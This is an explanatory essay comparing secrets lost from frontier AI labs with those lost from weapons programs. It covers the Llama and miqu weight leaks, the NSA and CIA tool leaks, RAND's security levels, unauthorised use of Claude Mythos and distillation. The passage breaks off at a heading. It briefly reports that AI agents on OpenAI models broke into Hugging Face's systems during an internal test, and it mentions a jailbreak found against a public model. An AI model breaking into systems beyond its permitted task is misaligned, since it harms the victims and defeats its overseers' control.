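# What leaks from frontier AI labs and what leaked from classified weapons programs

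## What a leak is, and how labs and states keep secrets

Frontier AI labs are companies that train some of the most capable AI models of their time. Like the state programs that build nuclear and other advanced weapons, they hold information that rivals and foreign governments want. States protect weapons information by classification, a legal system under which they mark information as secret, limit it to people they have vetted, and can prosecute anyone who passes it on. Labs depend on commercial secrecy, which means contracts, access controls and the threat of dismissal. Information has leaked from both labs and weapons programs, though often of different kinds and to different people.

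The Manhattan Project, the American effort that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, involved some 130,000 people, according to History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*. News of the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 still stunned the world, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom History News Network cites, thinks that an Army project for an atomic super-weapon was something of an "open secret" in Washington, but most Americans knew nothing of it. Soviet intelligence obtained technical details of the bomb from Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed it, and the project's agents learned of this only in late summer 1945, after the war, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*.

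The pattern is reversed at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. When its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, accounts of the quarrel reached the press within days. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with the file and the hardware to run it has the model. By autumn 2026 no theft of OpenAI's best weights had become public. Alper wrote in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report from that season, that few thefts of weights from any developer are known. She also described letters in which Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, asked five American companies for data on all known attempts to steal weights. Khanna had to ask for this data, so the lack of public reports is weaker evidence against thefts than it seems.

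### Leaks and their routes

Pozen (2013), in *The Leaky Leviathan*, a study of how the US government treats unlawful disclosures, found no settled definition of a leak among scholars or journalists. His working definition is a targeted disclosure of confidential information by a government insider to a member of the media, made outside any formal process and with an expectation of anonymity. This excludes spies, as Pozen intends, but it would also exclude most of what the Manhattan Project's own security officers called leaks. The project's declassified official history counts over 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorised people, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most of these seem to have been inadvertent.

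A comparison that takes in spies, careless employees and newspaper sources needs a broader sense. A leak, in that sense, is any escape of protected information to people not authorised to have it. It can happen by four routes:

- Insider disclosure: a person with authorised access gives information to the press, the public or an outside group.
- Espionage: someone covertly acquires secrets for a foreign state or a competitor.
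- Intrusion: an outsider breaks into the systems or premises that hold the information.
- Accidental exposure: someone makes information reachable by mistake, through loose talk or a misconfigured server, and nobody intends to disclose it.

The routes can overlap. A foreign intelligence service that hacks a lab commits both espionage and intrusion. A spy employed at the lab has the same access as an insider who calls a reporter. The spy and the insider differ in who receives the information and how secretly they hand it over.

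A release that the owner of the secret approves is an authorised disclosure, not a leak. The Atomic Heritage Foundation describes a clear case, the Smyth Report. The US government released this official account of the bomb project on 12 August 1945, days after the bombing of Nagasaki. The report named the secret sites and explained the basic physics. A company also makes an authorised disclosure when it publishes its model's weights for anyone to download.

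It can be hard to tell a leak from a release that the secret's owner disguises as one. Pozen's example is the 2012 newspaper stories about CIA drone strikes against suspected al-Qaeda militants in Yemen. Unnamed officials explained the program's purpose to reporters, and some said the Yemeni government had consented to the strikes, although the program's very existence was classified. Pozen supposes, for the sake of argument, that the President or his delegates approved these conversations, which would make the stories authorised disclosures, or "plants" in his terms. The same stories would be leaks if the officials had spoken without asking anyone. According to Pozen, many disclosures fall somewhere in between because superiors partly know about them and partly approve, and he coins the word "pleaks" for these. The government's rules do little to separate these cases, since they define an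 unauthorised disclosure as a transfer of classified information to an unauthorised recipient. Readers face the same difficulty when a story about an AI lab cites "a person familiar with the matter", because that person may be an executive with a product to promote.

Independent rediscovery also resembles a leak. An outsider works the secret out without receiving it, so the owner loses the secrecy although nothing has escaped. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, worried about this a good deal. One of his rules for the press was to keep project matters out of any publication whose readers knew enough science to guess what was going on, according to a passage of his memoir that appears in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025). Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, had gone further before the project existed.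 Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, quotes him as inclined to put "practically every physicist in the country" with relevant knowledge under control if practical results came near, though Bush added that the time had not come. His reasoning makes sense if the secret is a fact of nature that any good physicist may discover.

A 1979 article falls on the boundary between leaks and rediscovery. Howard Morland, a journalist without a security clearance, described the design of the hydrogen bomb for the magazine *The Progressive*. He used published material, but he also interviewed people in the weapons program and toured its plants. The US government won a court order against publication, then dropped the case months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information. Probably nobody, including Morland, could cleanly separate what he had inferred, which was rediscovery, from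 what insiders had let slip, which was a leak.

### Classification

The American classification system has three levels. *Executive Order 13526*, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), reserves Top Secret for information whose unauthorised release could reasonably be expected to cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security. The threshold is serious damage for Secret and damage for Confidential. These rules still applied in 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO). Under the same order, a leak does not by itself declassify information, even if it is widely published.

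To see classified information, a person must hold a clearance, which the state grants after a background investigation, and must need that particular information for their work. Clearance is a judgement about risk, and officials sometimes overrule an investigator's concerns. In 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer, Lt. Col. Boris Pash, concluded that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, might still have ties to the Communist Party. Groves ordered the clearance anyway, calling Oppenheimer "absolutely essential to the project".

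Compartmentation is a thorough application of need-to-know, in which each person receives only the information that his or her task requires. The Manhattan Project used it extensively, according to the National Counterintelligence Center. Managers split up plant blueprints so that no one reader could understand the whole. They required suppliers to make and assemble equipment at different places, and divided orders for raw materials among several firms to hide what the materials were for. Workers at the electromagnetic plant, which enriched uranium, received a plausible but false explanation of what they were making.

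Even at the time, people disagreed about whether compartmentation slowed the work. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that it had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, because scientists who each had half of an idea never met. Groves thought it sped the work up by keeping people on their own jobs. Neither man was neutral, and no one can rerun the project to check. But there is some evidence for Szilard's view in how Los Alamos was run. The hardest problems were there, and Oppenheimer insisted on weekly scientific meetings and got them, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, although this relaxed compartmentation at the site whose secrets a spy would most want.

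The US Congress created a separate legal category for nuclear weapons information, Restricted Data, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material for them, and the use of that material to generate energy. Information is normally classified only when an official decides it should be, but Restricted Data is "born secret", meaning that it is classified from the moment anyone creates it until the government decides to release it. Read literally, the rule applies even to a private physicist's own idea, and the government used it against Morland's article.

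### Commercial secrecy

Labs cannot make their research born secret, so they have new employees sign agreements to keep what they learn at work confidential, usually even after they leave. They also limit who can open which files. Some of these limits are technical. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in May 2025 that access to its model weights requires two people's approval, and that it caps the rate at which data can leave the systems where the weights are stored. Weights files are very large, so this cap can slow someone stealing them, but it would not slow someone copying a one-page memo. A company can fire an employee who talks, and for most breaches that is the heaviest penalty it can impose by itself.

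The Espionage Act of 1917 and several other American statutes make it a crime to pass on defence secrets, although Pozen counted only about a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the press in the Act's first ninety-six years. Stealing a company's trade secrets is also a federal crime, but an employee who merely breaks a confidentiality agreement normally faces a civil suit. A trade secret loses its legal protection once it is generally known.

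In daily practice, labs and states keep secrets in more similar ways than these laws suggest. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy* describes how every worker in the Manhattan District, from scientist to construction hand, signed a pledge of silence. When officers traced a breach to an employee, they usually reprimanded the person, mentioned the Espionage Act and gave a warning. According to the project's own history, as FAS reports it, the reasons for silence were largely patriotism and loyalty to the men at the front. A lab also depends on its staff wanting to keep quiet, but it can't appeal to a war effort.

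### Five kinds of information

"The secret" of a weapons program or a lab is really several secrets, and they differ in how easily they travel.

| Kind of information | In a weapons program | In an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Finished systems | A warhead, an aircraft, a working cyber tool | Model weights |
| What systems reveal in use | Fallout from a test, wreckage, code left on a target's computers | Answers to users' queries |
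| Methods | Designs and production processes | Architectures, training recipes, source code |
| Existence and schedule | That a project exists, and when it will deliver | Unannounced models and release dates |
| Internal deliberation | Disputes over policy and use | Board conflicts, safety memos, staff objections |

The leaders of the bomb project made some of these distinctions. In June 1943 Groves, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who headed the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, agreed on what Chicago and Los Alamos could tell each other. They barred exchanges on production reactors and on weapons. They listed time schedules separately, and a date is easy to pass on because it fits in one sentence and takes no physics to understand.

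A stolen method is much harder to use than a stolen model. Part of any method is tacit knowledge, skill that people gain by practice and that documents do not fully convey, so a thief with the complete drawings may still fail to build what they show. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, explains that users can run a model with public weights on their own hardware, where the developer's safeguards no longer hold. A thief with a stolen weights file could do the same.

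The information a system reveals in use fits the definition of a leak least well. A lab sells customers access to its model's answers, and a competitor can train its own model on those answers to give it some of the original's abilities, a technique called distillation. The lab permitted the release of each answer, but not the transfer of abilities that the answers together make possible.

### Secret from whom

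A lab or state may keep a secret from the public, the press, competitors or hostile states, and the same secrecy measures can work against one of these audiences and fail against another.

The original aims of Groves's system were to keep the Axis powers ignorant, to avoid spurring Germany's own atomic work, and to preserve surprise. It also kept most of the US Congress from learning about the project. By early 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the coming fiscal year, so in February the Secretary of War and two colleagues briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives, who promised to pass the money without revealing its purpose. Most other members learned nothing that year. By April a Soviet agent in Chicago had obtained considerable technical information from employees of the Metallurgical Laboratory and passed it to the Soviet consulate in New York, which then knew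 more about the bomb project than most members of Congress did.

The system seems to have worked against Germany. The National Counterintelligence Center writes that project leaders uncovered no Axis espionage during the war. That finding deserves some caution, because the project misjudged its success against the Soviet Union. Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, found a page of the project's internal history, written in 1944, whose writers believed that prompt action had prevented any substantial leak of information. The detection lag, the time between a leak and its discovery, was long enough for them to record a failure as a success.

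AI labs have a harder time telling customers, competitors and rival states apart. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six China-based firms of large-scale distillation of the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Both accusations come from one side of a rivalry. If they are right, the firms used the models as customers, competed with the labs and strengthened a rival state, so a lab that opens its model to customers has partly opened it to competitors and rival states.

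The audiences also differ in what they do with a secret. A newspaper prints it, so everyone has it, including hostile states, and the owner knows at once, while a spy keeps it quiet.

### Why nuclear programs, and which others

Nuclear programs are the main comparison, partly because much of their record is now public. The US Department of Energy has published all thirty-six volumes of the Manhattan Project's official history, except for a few passages that the CIA withheld. The project was also the model for much that followed, and FAS credits it with establishing or refining compartmentation, hidden budgets and cover stories for secret sites. Because a rival state stole the project's methods, historians can ask how much the theft helped.

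The comparison is weakest for finished systems. A warhead can't be copied onto a drive as model weights can, and a country that has the design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium. Cyber weapons are much more like model weights. When a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools of the US National Security Agency in 2016 and 2017, the agency still had its own copies. Secret aircraft are a better test of whether a state can hide something it has to use in the open. The US Air Force flew the F-117 stealth aircraft for seven years before admitting its existence in 1988. Biological programs need few visible facilities and a great deal of practised skill. The Soviet Union ran a huge one behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and Western governments grasped its scale only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989.

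## Leaked model weights and leaked digital weapons

A lab may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on chips, data and staff to train one frontier model. Anyone who copies the model's weights gets nearly everything that spending produced, and the copy works as well as the original.

### How large the file is

Engineers also call the individual weights parameters. The size of the file depends on how many parameters there are and how precisely the lab stores each one. The largest version of Llama, a language model that Meta made in early 2023, has 65 billion parameters, which fill 130 gigabytes at 2 bytes each. A connection of 1 gigabit per second carries 125 megabytes every second, so it would move the file in about 17 minutes. Labs seldom publish the size of their best models now, but a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters at 1 byte each would fill 1 terabyte and take about 2.2 hours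 to move over the same connection.

| Model | File size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 billion parameters, 2 bytes each | 130 GB | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| 70 billion parameters, half a byte each | 35 GB | 5 minutes | 3 days |
| 1 trillion parameters, 1 byte each | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 93 days |

The 35-gigabyte file is small because of quantisation, which means storing each number less precisely. A quantised model loses some quality, often not much, but runs on cheaper hardware.

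Anthropic's cap on outgoing data is meant to give the lab's staff time to notice a leak. At 1 megabit per second, a speed chosen only for illustration, a terabyte would take three months to get out.

A thief who stole the weights would still need hardware to run them. Holding a terabyte of weights takes thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and answering queries at a useful speed takes more. Any sizeable company can rent those chips. The thief would not get the people who can build the next model, and the stolen one would fall behind as rivals improved. Research know-how is much harder to steal all at once. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that, unlike weights, it generally can't be isolated as a single digital artifact, because it is spread over code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

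A thief who steals a warhead gains one and leaves the owner with one fewer, so the owner can discover the loss by counting. Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so there is no missing item to notice.

The owner can't take back a leaked copy either. In September 2026, Anthropic revealed that it had banned the accounts of users who had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News explains that Anthropic could do this partly because the model runs on systems the company oversees. If those users had had the weights, they could have run the model without an Anthropic account.

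### Llama

Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced Llama in February 2023 and invited people to apply for access, deciding each application separately. It approved researchers, government officials and members of civil society, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, and gave them the model's weights, not just access through a website.

This arrangement lasted about a week. On Friday 3 March, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of the model, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Everyone who downloads a file by torrent also passes pieces of it on to others, so there is no central server to switch off. More torrents followed. Someone filed a request on Meta's page at the code-sharing site GitHub, asking the company to add the torrent link there, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large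 language model widely available online*.

Meta sent takedown requests over the next few weeks, and GitHub removed at least one repository that helped people download the files, but this did little to stop the files from spreading. By 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov had released software that could run the smallest of Llama's four versions on an ordinary laptop.

Meta said little in public. A spokesperson told CyberScoop that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta also said it would not give up its open research practices. In July 2023 it released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use commercially.

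Meta did not publicly name whoever uploaded the Llama files. It was most likely someone Meta had approved for access, or someone close to an approved person, because many approved people had the files and the torrent appeared soon after Meta began taking applications. That would make the leak an insider disclosure, although the insider worked outside Meta.

The Llama leak was serious by the standards of the time. Vice described it as the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. CyberScoop reported that the model matched or beat much larger models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 on standard tests, and that it was now the most powerful language model the public could obtain. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought the leak had left Llama in the worst possible position, because much of the public still lacked access while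 every malicious actor who wanted the model could get it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried that nobody knew everything such models could do, so each wide release was a gamble.

It is hard to say how much harm the leak did. People could use Llama for spam and disinformation, as CyberScoop warned, but Meta gave away a better model four months later, and after that nobody needed the leaked one. Meta lost control over who had the model, but judging by that later release, it lost little that it wanted to keep.

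### Miqu

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. The model did very well on common tests and came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one of them. Its instructions for formatting queries matched those of Mistral, a French AI company, and people began to guess that the name stood for "Mistral quantised". VentureBeat reported the speculation, including a theory that Mistral had secretly leaked the model.

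Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then explained that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a quantised copy of an old model. Mistral had quickly built the model from Meta's Llama 2 to start working with a few selected customers, and had given them copies.

The copy also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that lets a developer recognise its model or tell customers' copies apart. Mensch did not say whether Mistral had used it to identify the customer. A watermark can help an owner find out who leaked a model, and may deter some people from leaking one, but it doesn't stop a file from spreading. Users soon converted the model back to a less compressed format, which makes it easier to train further but can't restore the precision that quantisation removes.

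Mensch seems not to have asked Hugging Face to take the files down. He left a comment on the page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". His relaxed reply was good publicity and suited a company that already gave many of its models away. It also fits the theory that Mistral planned the leak, but Mensch's account is more specific, and a planned leak would have meant falsely blaming a customer.

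### Whether anyone has stolen a closed model

If Mensch's account of the miqu leak and the most likely explanation of the Llama leak are right, Meta and Mistral had given the files to outsiders, and in each case an outsider leaked them without having to break into anything.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't give customers the weights of their best models. Customers send in queries and get answers back. As of late November 2026, no one had publicly documented the theft of a complete set of weights for one of these closed frontier models. In April, unauthorised users did reach Anthropic's unreleased model Claude Mythos through a contractor's access, as ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026) reports, but they were only able to use the model and did not obtain its weights.

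The nearest recent case is at Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models for others. On 6 October 2026, it found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the company said in its first notice that it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models. On 9 November, it said the intruder had accessed secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights for a limited set of accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the phrase "incomplete models", which could mean parts of files or models still in training.

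Fireworks mainly runs open models and isn't a frontier lab. It linked the October intrusion to criminals who resell stolen access to AI models, so they may not have been after the weights. The month between the two notices matters here because the October statement of "no evidence of access" was apparently honest but wrong.

The absence of reported thefts from frontier labs is even weaker evidence, because a lab that discovers a theft often doesn't have to tell the public. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report a theft of weights to the state only if it results in death or injury. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models agree to report thefts even if no one is hurt, but they report to the EU's AI Office, not to the public.

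How the public learns of a breach can depend on who the victim is. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that agents running on two of its own models had done this during an internal test, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. The public therefore first heard about the break-in from the victim. If someone steals a lab's weights, the lab is the victim, and it may be the only party other than the thief that knows.

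Governments may know more than they publish. None of the five findings in the House Homeland Security Committee's November 2026 report on Chinese AI models mentions stolen weights in its heading, but the report also has a classified annex.

There is some evidence on the other side. If a thief published a frontier model, the theft would be discovered within days, as happened with miqu, and a criminal who demanded a ransom would at least alert the lab. A theft would therefore go unnoticed mainly if the thief kept quiet, and that thief would most plausibly be a state. The distillation that American agencies attributed to Chinese firms in September is slight evidence against this possibility too. A firm that already had the weights could query its own copy in private, instead of sending enormous numbers of queries through accounts that the lab can detect and close. But an intelligence service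 that had stolen the weights might not share them with commercial firms, and a firm with one stolen model could still want answers from a newer one.

Outsiders can say only that no theft of a closed frontier model has become public. Probably no one who wanted publicity has stolen one. The public record contains almost no evidence about quiet thefts by states, and it would probably look much the same if one had happened.

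### The NSA's tools

Intelligence agencies build software that breaks into computers by exploiting flaws in the programs running on them. Like model weights, these cyber weapons are finished systems that anyone can copy. The United States classified its cyber weapons but lost large collections of them twice between 2016 and 2017.

In August 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers announced that it had hacking tools from a team that security researchers had linked to the US National Security Agency (NSA). The group released a sample and offered the rest at auction, but hardly anyone bid. In April 2017 it published a large set of tools for free, including EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows.

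Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations had not installed it. On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry, which locked people's files and demanded payment, used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Hospitals in England had to cancel thousands of appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. At the end of June another program, NotPetya, spread from Ukraine with the help of the same tool and destroyed data at companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. Both governments attributed it to the Russian military, and the White House put the damage at more than $10 billion.

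If those attributions are right, two hostile states used an American weapon against other countries within eleven weeks of its publication, without needing to understand how the NSA had found the flaw.

Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the files. In August 2016 the FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had been taking secret material home for about two decades. A judge sentenced him to nine years in prison in 2019, but prosecutors never charged him with giving anything to the group. The US government had far greater powers to investigate than Meta had after the Llama leak, but it has publicly come no closer to naming a source.

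### The CIA's tools

WikiLeaks began releasing files from the CIA's hacking division in March 2017 under the name Vault 7. The files described tools for breaking into phones, computers and televisions. WikiLeaks at first withheld most of the working code, and no outbreak like WannaCry followed.

This time investigators found the source, Joshua Schulte, a software engineer who had worked in the division. He had copied the material in the spring of 2016 and passed it to WikiLeaks. The jury at his first trial, in 2020, could not agree on the main charges. A second jury convicted him in July 2022. In February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, a term that also covered convictions for possessing images of child sexual abuse.

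The CIA set up a task force to find out how this could happen, and Senator Ron Wyden released part of its 2017 report in 2020. The task force found that the division had concentrated on building weapons and neglected the security of its own systems. It had not compartmented most of its sensitive tools, staff shared administrators' passwords, and old data stayed open to users indefinitely. The task force could not determine how much Schulte had taken, and its estimates ran from 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes.

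The CIA learned of the loss from WikiLeaks, about a year after the theft. Its task force wrote that if a foreign state had stolen the data and kept it secret, "we might still be unaware of the loss". The CIA's failure to detect the theft of its own most sensitive software is a good reason to be careful when any lab says it has seen no sign of theft.

### Does copying explain the leaks?

The NSA's and the CIA's tools leaked despite classification, and Llama and miqu leaked despite commercial secrecy. One explanation is that the way a secret is protected matters less than the form it takes. On this view, a secret that fits in a file will eventually leak, whoever guards it and whatever the penalty.

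There is no confirmed case of anyone stealing a warhead, which seems to support this, but the evidence is weak because warheads differ from software in many ways. They are heavy, they are kept under armed guard, and their owners can count them. Any of these differences might explain the lack of confirmed thefts just as well as the fact that warheads can't be copied.

Closed frontier weights are harder to explain this way. They are as easy to copy as Llama's were and worth far more to a thief, so if ease of copying alone determined what leaks, at least one set should have appeared on a torrent by now. Unless there have been thefts that never became public, something else must be protecting them.

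The most likely explanation is custody, meaning who holds copies and under what controls. Meta sent Llama to everyone it approved, and Mistral gave its model to customers. The CIA kept its tools in-house but left them accessible to staff who did not need them, which is much the kind of laxity Groves had designed compartmentation to prevent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not give customers the weights of their best models. They run those models in large data centres, some of which belong to cloud companies, so their custody is wider than it sounds, but it is still much narrower than Meta's was in 2023.

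Security can also be good or bad under either regime, whether a state or a company holds the file, and a 40-year prison sentence can't undo a leak. The threat of prison may well have deterred other people from doing what Schulte did, but there is no way to count them, so these cases can't show that criminal penalties make no difference.

Whether a secret can be copied does seem to determine what happens after it leaks. None of the four owners got its secret back. Meta's takedown requests failed, Mistral didn't make any, and the US government could neither remove EternalBlue from the internet nor stop North Korea from using it.

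Once the software flaw behind a leaked cyber weapon is public, the software's maker can patch it. Microsoft patched the flaw that EternalBlue exploits before WannaCry struck, and computers with the patch installed were safe from EternalBlue. Nobody can issue a patch that disables a stolen model. The model becomes less valuable as better ones appear, but it keeps whatever dangerous abilities it had when it was copied.

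### Five levels of security

Most discussions of which thieves a lab could stop use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. They identified 38 ways of attacking weights, estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, and proposed protective measures for five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is defined by the strongest attacker that a lab at that level could probably stop.

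| Level | Attacker the lab could probably stop | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
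| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The sums are only order-of-magnitude estimates. A state could plausibly pay a billion dollars for a model that cost about that much to train, particularly if it believes the model has military uses.

The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, says that labs' levels on this scale are "not publicly stated anywhere" and can give only her own estimate. She also says that some labs still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops as well as in data centres, though she expects this to become rarer.

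The labs' own statements are more general. Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025 to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. It did not aim to stop states that target the company specifically, or sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have or can get lasting access to the systems that handle the weights. xAI, which makes Grok, wrote in its 2025 risk framework that its security was enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses RAND's levels directly. It recommends SL2 for models that reach some of its danger thresholds and SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations are for future models, and the framework doesn't include the level Google has reached.

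Anthropic's exceptions closely match what went wrong in classified programs. Schulte was a skilled engineer with long access to the systems he stole from. The Soviet agents who obtained the bomb's design worked for a state that had singled out the project. Anthropic deserves credit for naming these exceptions, because a vaguer promise would have sounded better. But an outsider can't conclude from its 2025 statement that a spy on the staff would fail.

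*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes a higher minimum, under which labs should be able to defeat the attackers that correspond to SL4, with technical and financial help from the US government. The proposal covers models that a lab uses internally before release or never releases. These can be a lab's most capable models, and a policy that ties security to public release would give them the weakest protection during the period when they are most valuable. OpenAI's safety framework already states that an internal model may need extra security, which the proposal treats as an exception among labs.

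SL5, the highest security level anyone has defined, would take much more. The first draft of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which appeared in 2026, cautiously describes the aim as a posture that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by institutions whose techniques are years ahead of what is publicly known. The draft also calls for rules that interfere as little as possible with productivity. Researchers need to work with the weights every day, so a lab that locks them up too tightly will slow its own progress, much as Szilard said compartmentation had slowed work on the bomb.

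In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo doubts that companies can be left to solve the problem at their own pace and calls for a national effort, partly because AI will make weaker attackers stronger. The break-in at Hugging Face gives this some support, since AI agents carried out the whole attack without a person directing each step. RAND's table assumes that an operation at the SL4 level needs about a hundred people. If agents can do much of their work, a criminal group might manage what only a state agency could do in 2024, and a lab could fall to a lower security level without changing its defenses.

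## What a system gives away when it is used

A lab can keep a model's weights safe and still lose much of their value. Outsiders may use a model the lab meant to keep from them. They may also learn enough from its answers to improve their own model, without seeing how the lab trained it. States lose weapons secrets in much the same way. A rival can learn from an explosion that a bomb works, and from a crashed aircraft how its designers built it.

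### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them. For example, the company used Mythos to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*).

The model's technical report, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), is dated 7 April, the day of the announcement, although draft posts exposed by mistake had already revealed the model. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything comparable. Reports differ on how many there were. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* gives 40 technology firms, while The Next Web's *Unauthorized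 users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* gives 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and around 40 more.

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with what it knew of Anthropic's habits, partly from an earlier breach at the AI training company Mercor.

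Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documents. The group also supplied screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that it could use the model in late April but much weaker evidence for the rest of its story. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the source told Bloomberg that the group had used Mythos regularly but not for cybersecurity. Nobody outside Anthropic and its vendor could check that claim.

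Anthropic confirmed much less. It told reporters that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems and had detected no breach beyond them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. The latest account of the outcome is *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin dated 28 April from California's state cybersecurity centre, CAL-CSIC. The centre put the number of intruders at three and passed on Anthropic's assurance that it had revoked their access and had no other access concerns. The bulletin dates the model's release a week too late, so its other details may also be unreliable. Anthropic appears to have published no findings, and the public still doesn't know what the three people asked the model to do.

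Anthropic probably took about two weeks to detect the intrusion, and it seems to have found out because somebody talked to a journalist. Once it knew, it could shut the intruders out, which Meta could not do with Llama.

David Lindner, a security officer at the firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", since thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. It is reasonable to expect a leak when that many people have access, although this group came in through a vendor. Lindner also concluded that China must already have got in, but he was guessing.

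Two months later, the White House apparently had a similar suspicion. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one unnamed person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports instead a suspicion that the group had used a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that Amazon's researchers had found in Fable 5, the public version of Mythos. Those would be two separate events, and nobody has published evidence for either. Anthropic told Albergotti that the White House never raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak and the export controls.

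On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from providing either model to foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic then disabled both for all users, although some American partners in Glasswing kept their access to the preview, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. Nolan writes that the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial model already in wide public use. The order covered even foreigners who only typed questions into the model, so the government was legally treating the use of a model much like the export of a sensitive machine.

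### How distillation works

The people who reached Mythos got its help only while their access lasted, but distillation gives an outsider a model to keep. It trains one model, called the student, on the answers of another, called the teacher. The student is usually the weaker of the two.

A model writes by choosing one token after another, a token being a word or part of a word. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

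−Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token. The sum is small when the student would have written nearly the same answer. In the original form of the technique, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described in 2015, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible output. A lab's customers normally see only the words the model chose, so each answer teaches the student less.

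The teacher can also score the student's attempts at a task, and training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This lets the student improve on tasks for which the developer has no example answers.

Labs distil their own models all the time, to make smaller and cheaper versions. Most forbid customers to build competing models this way.

### The campaigns of 2026

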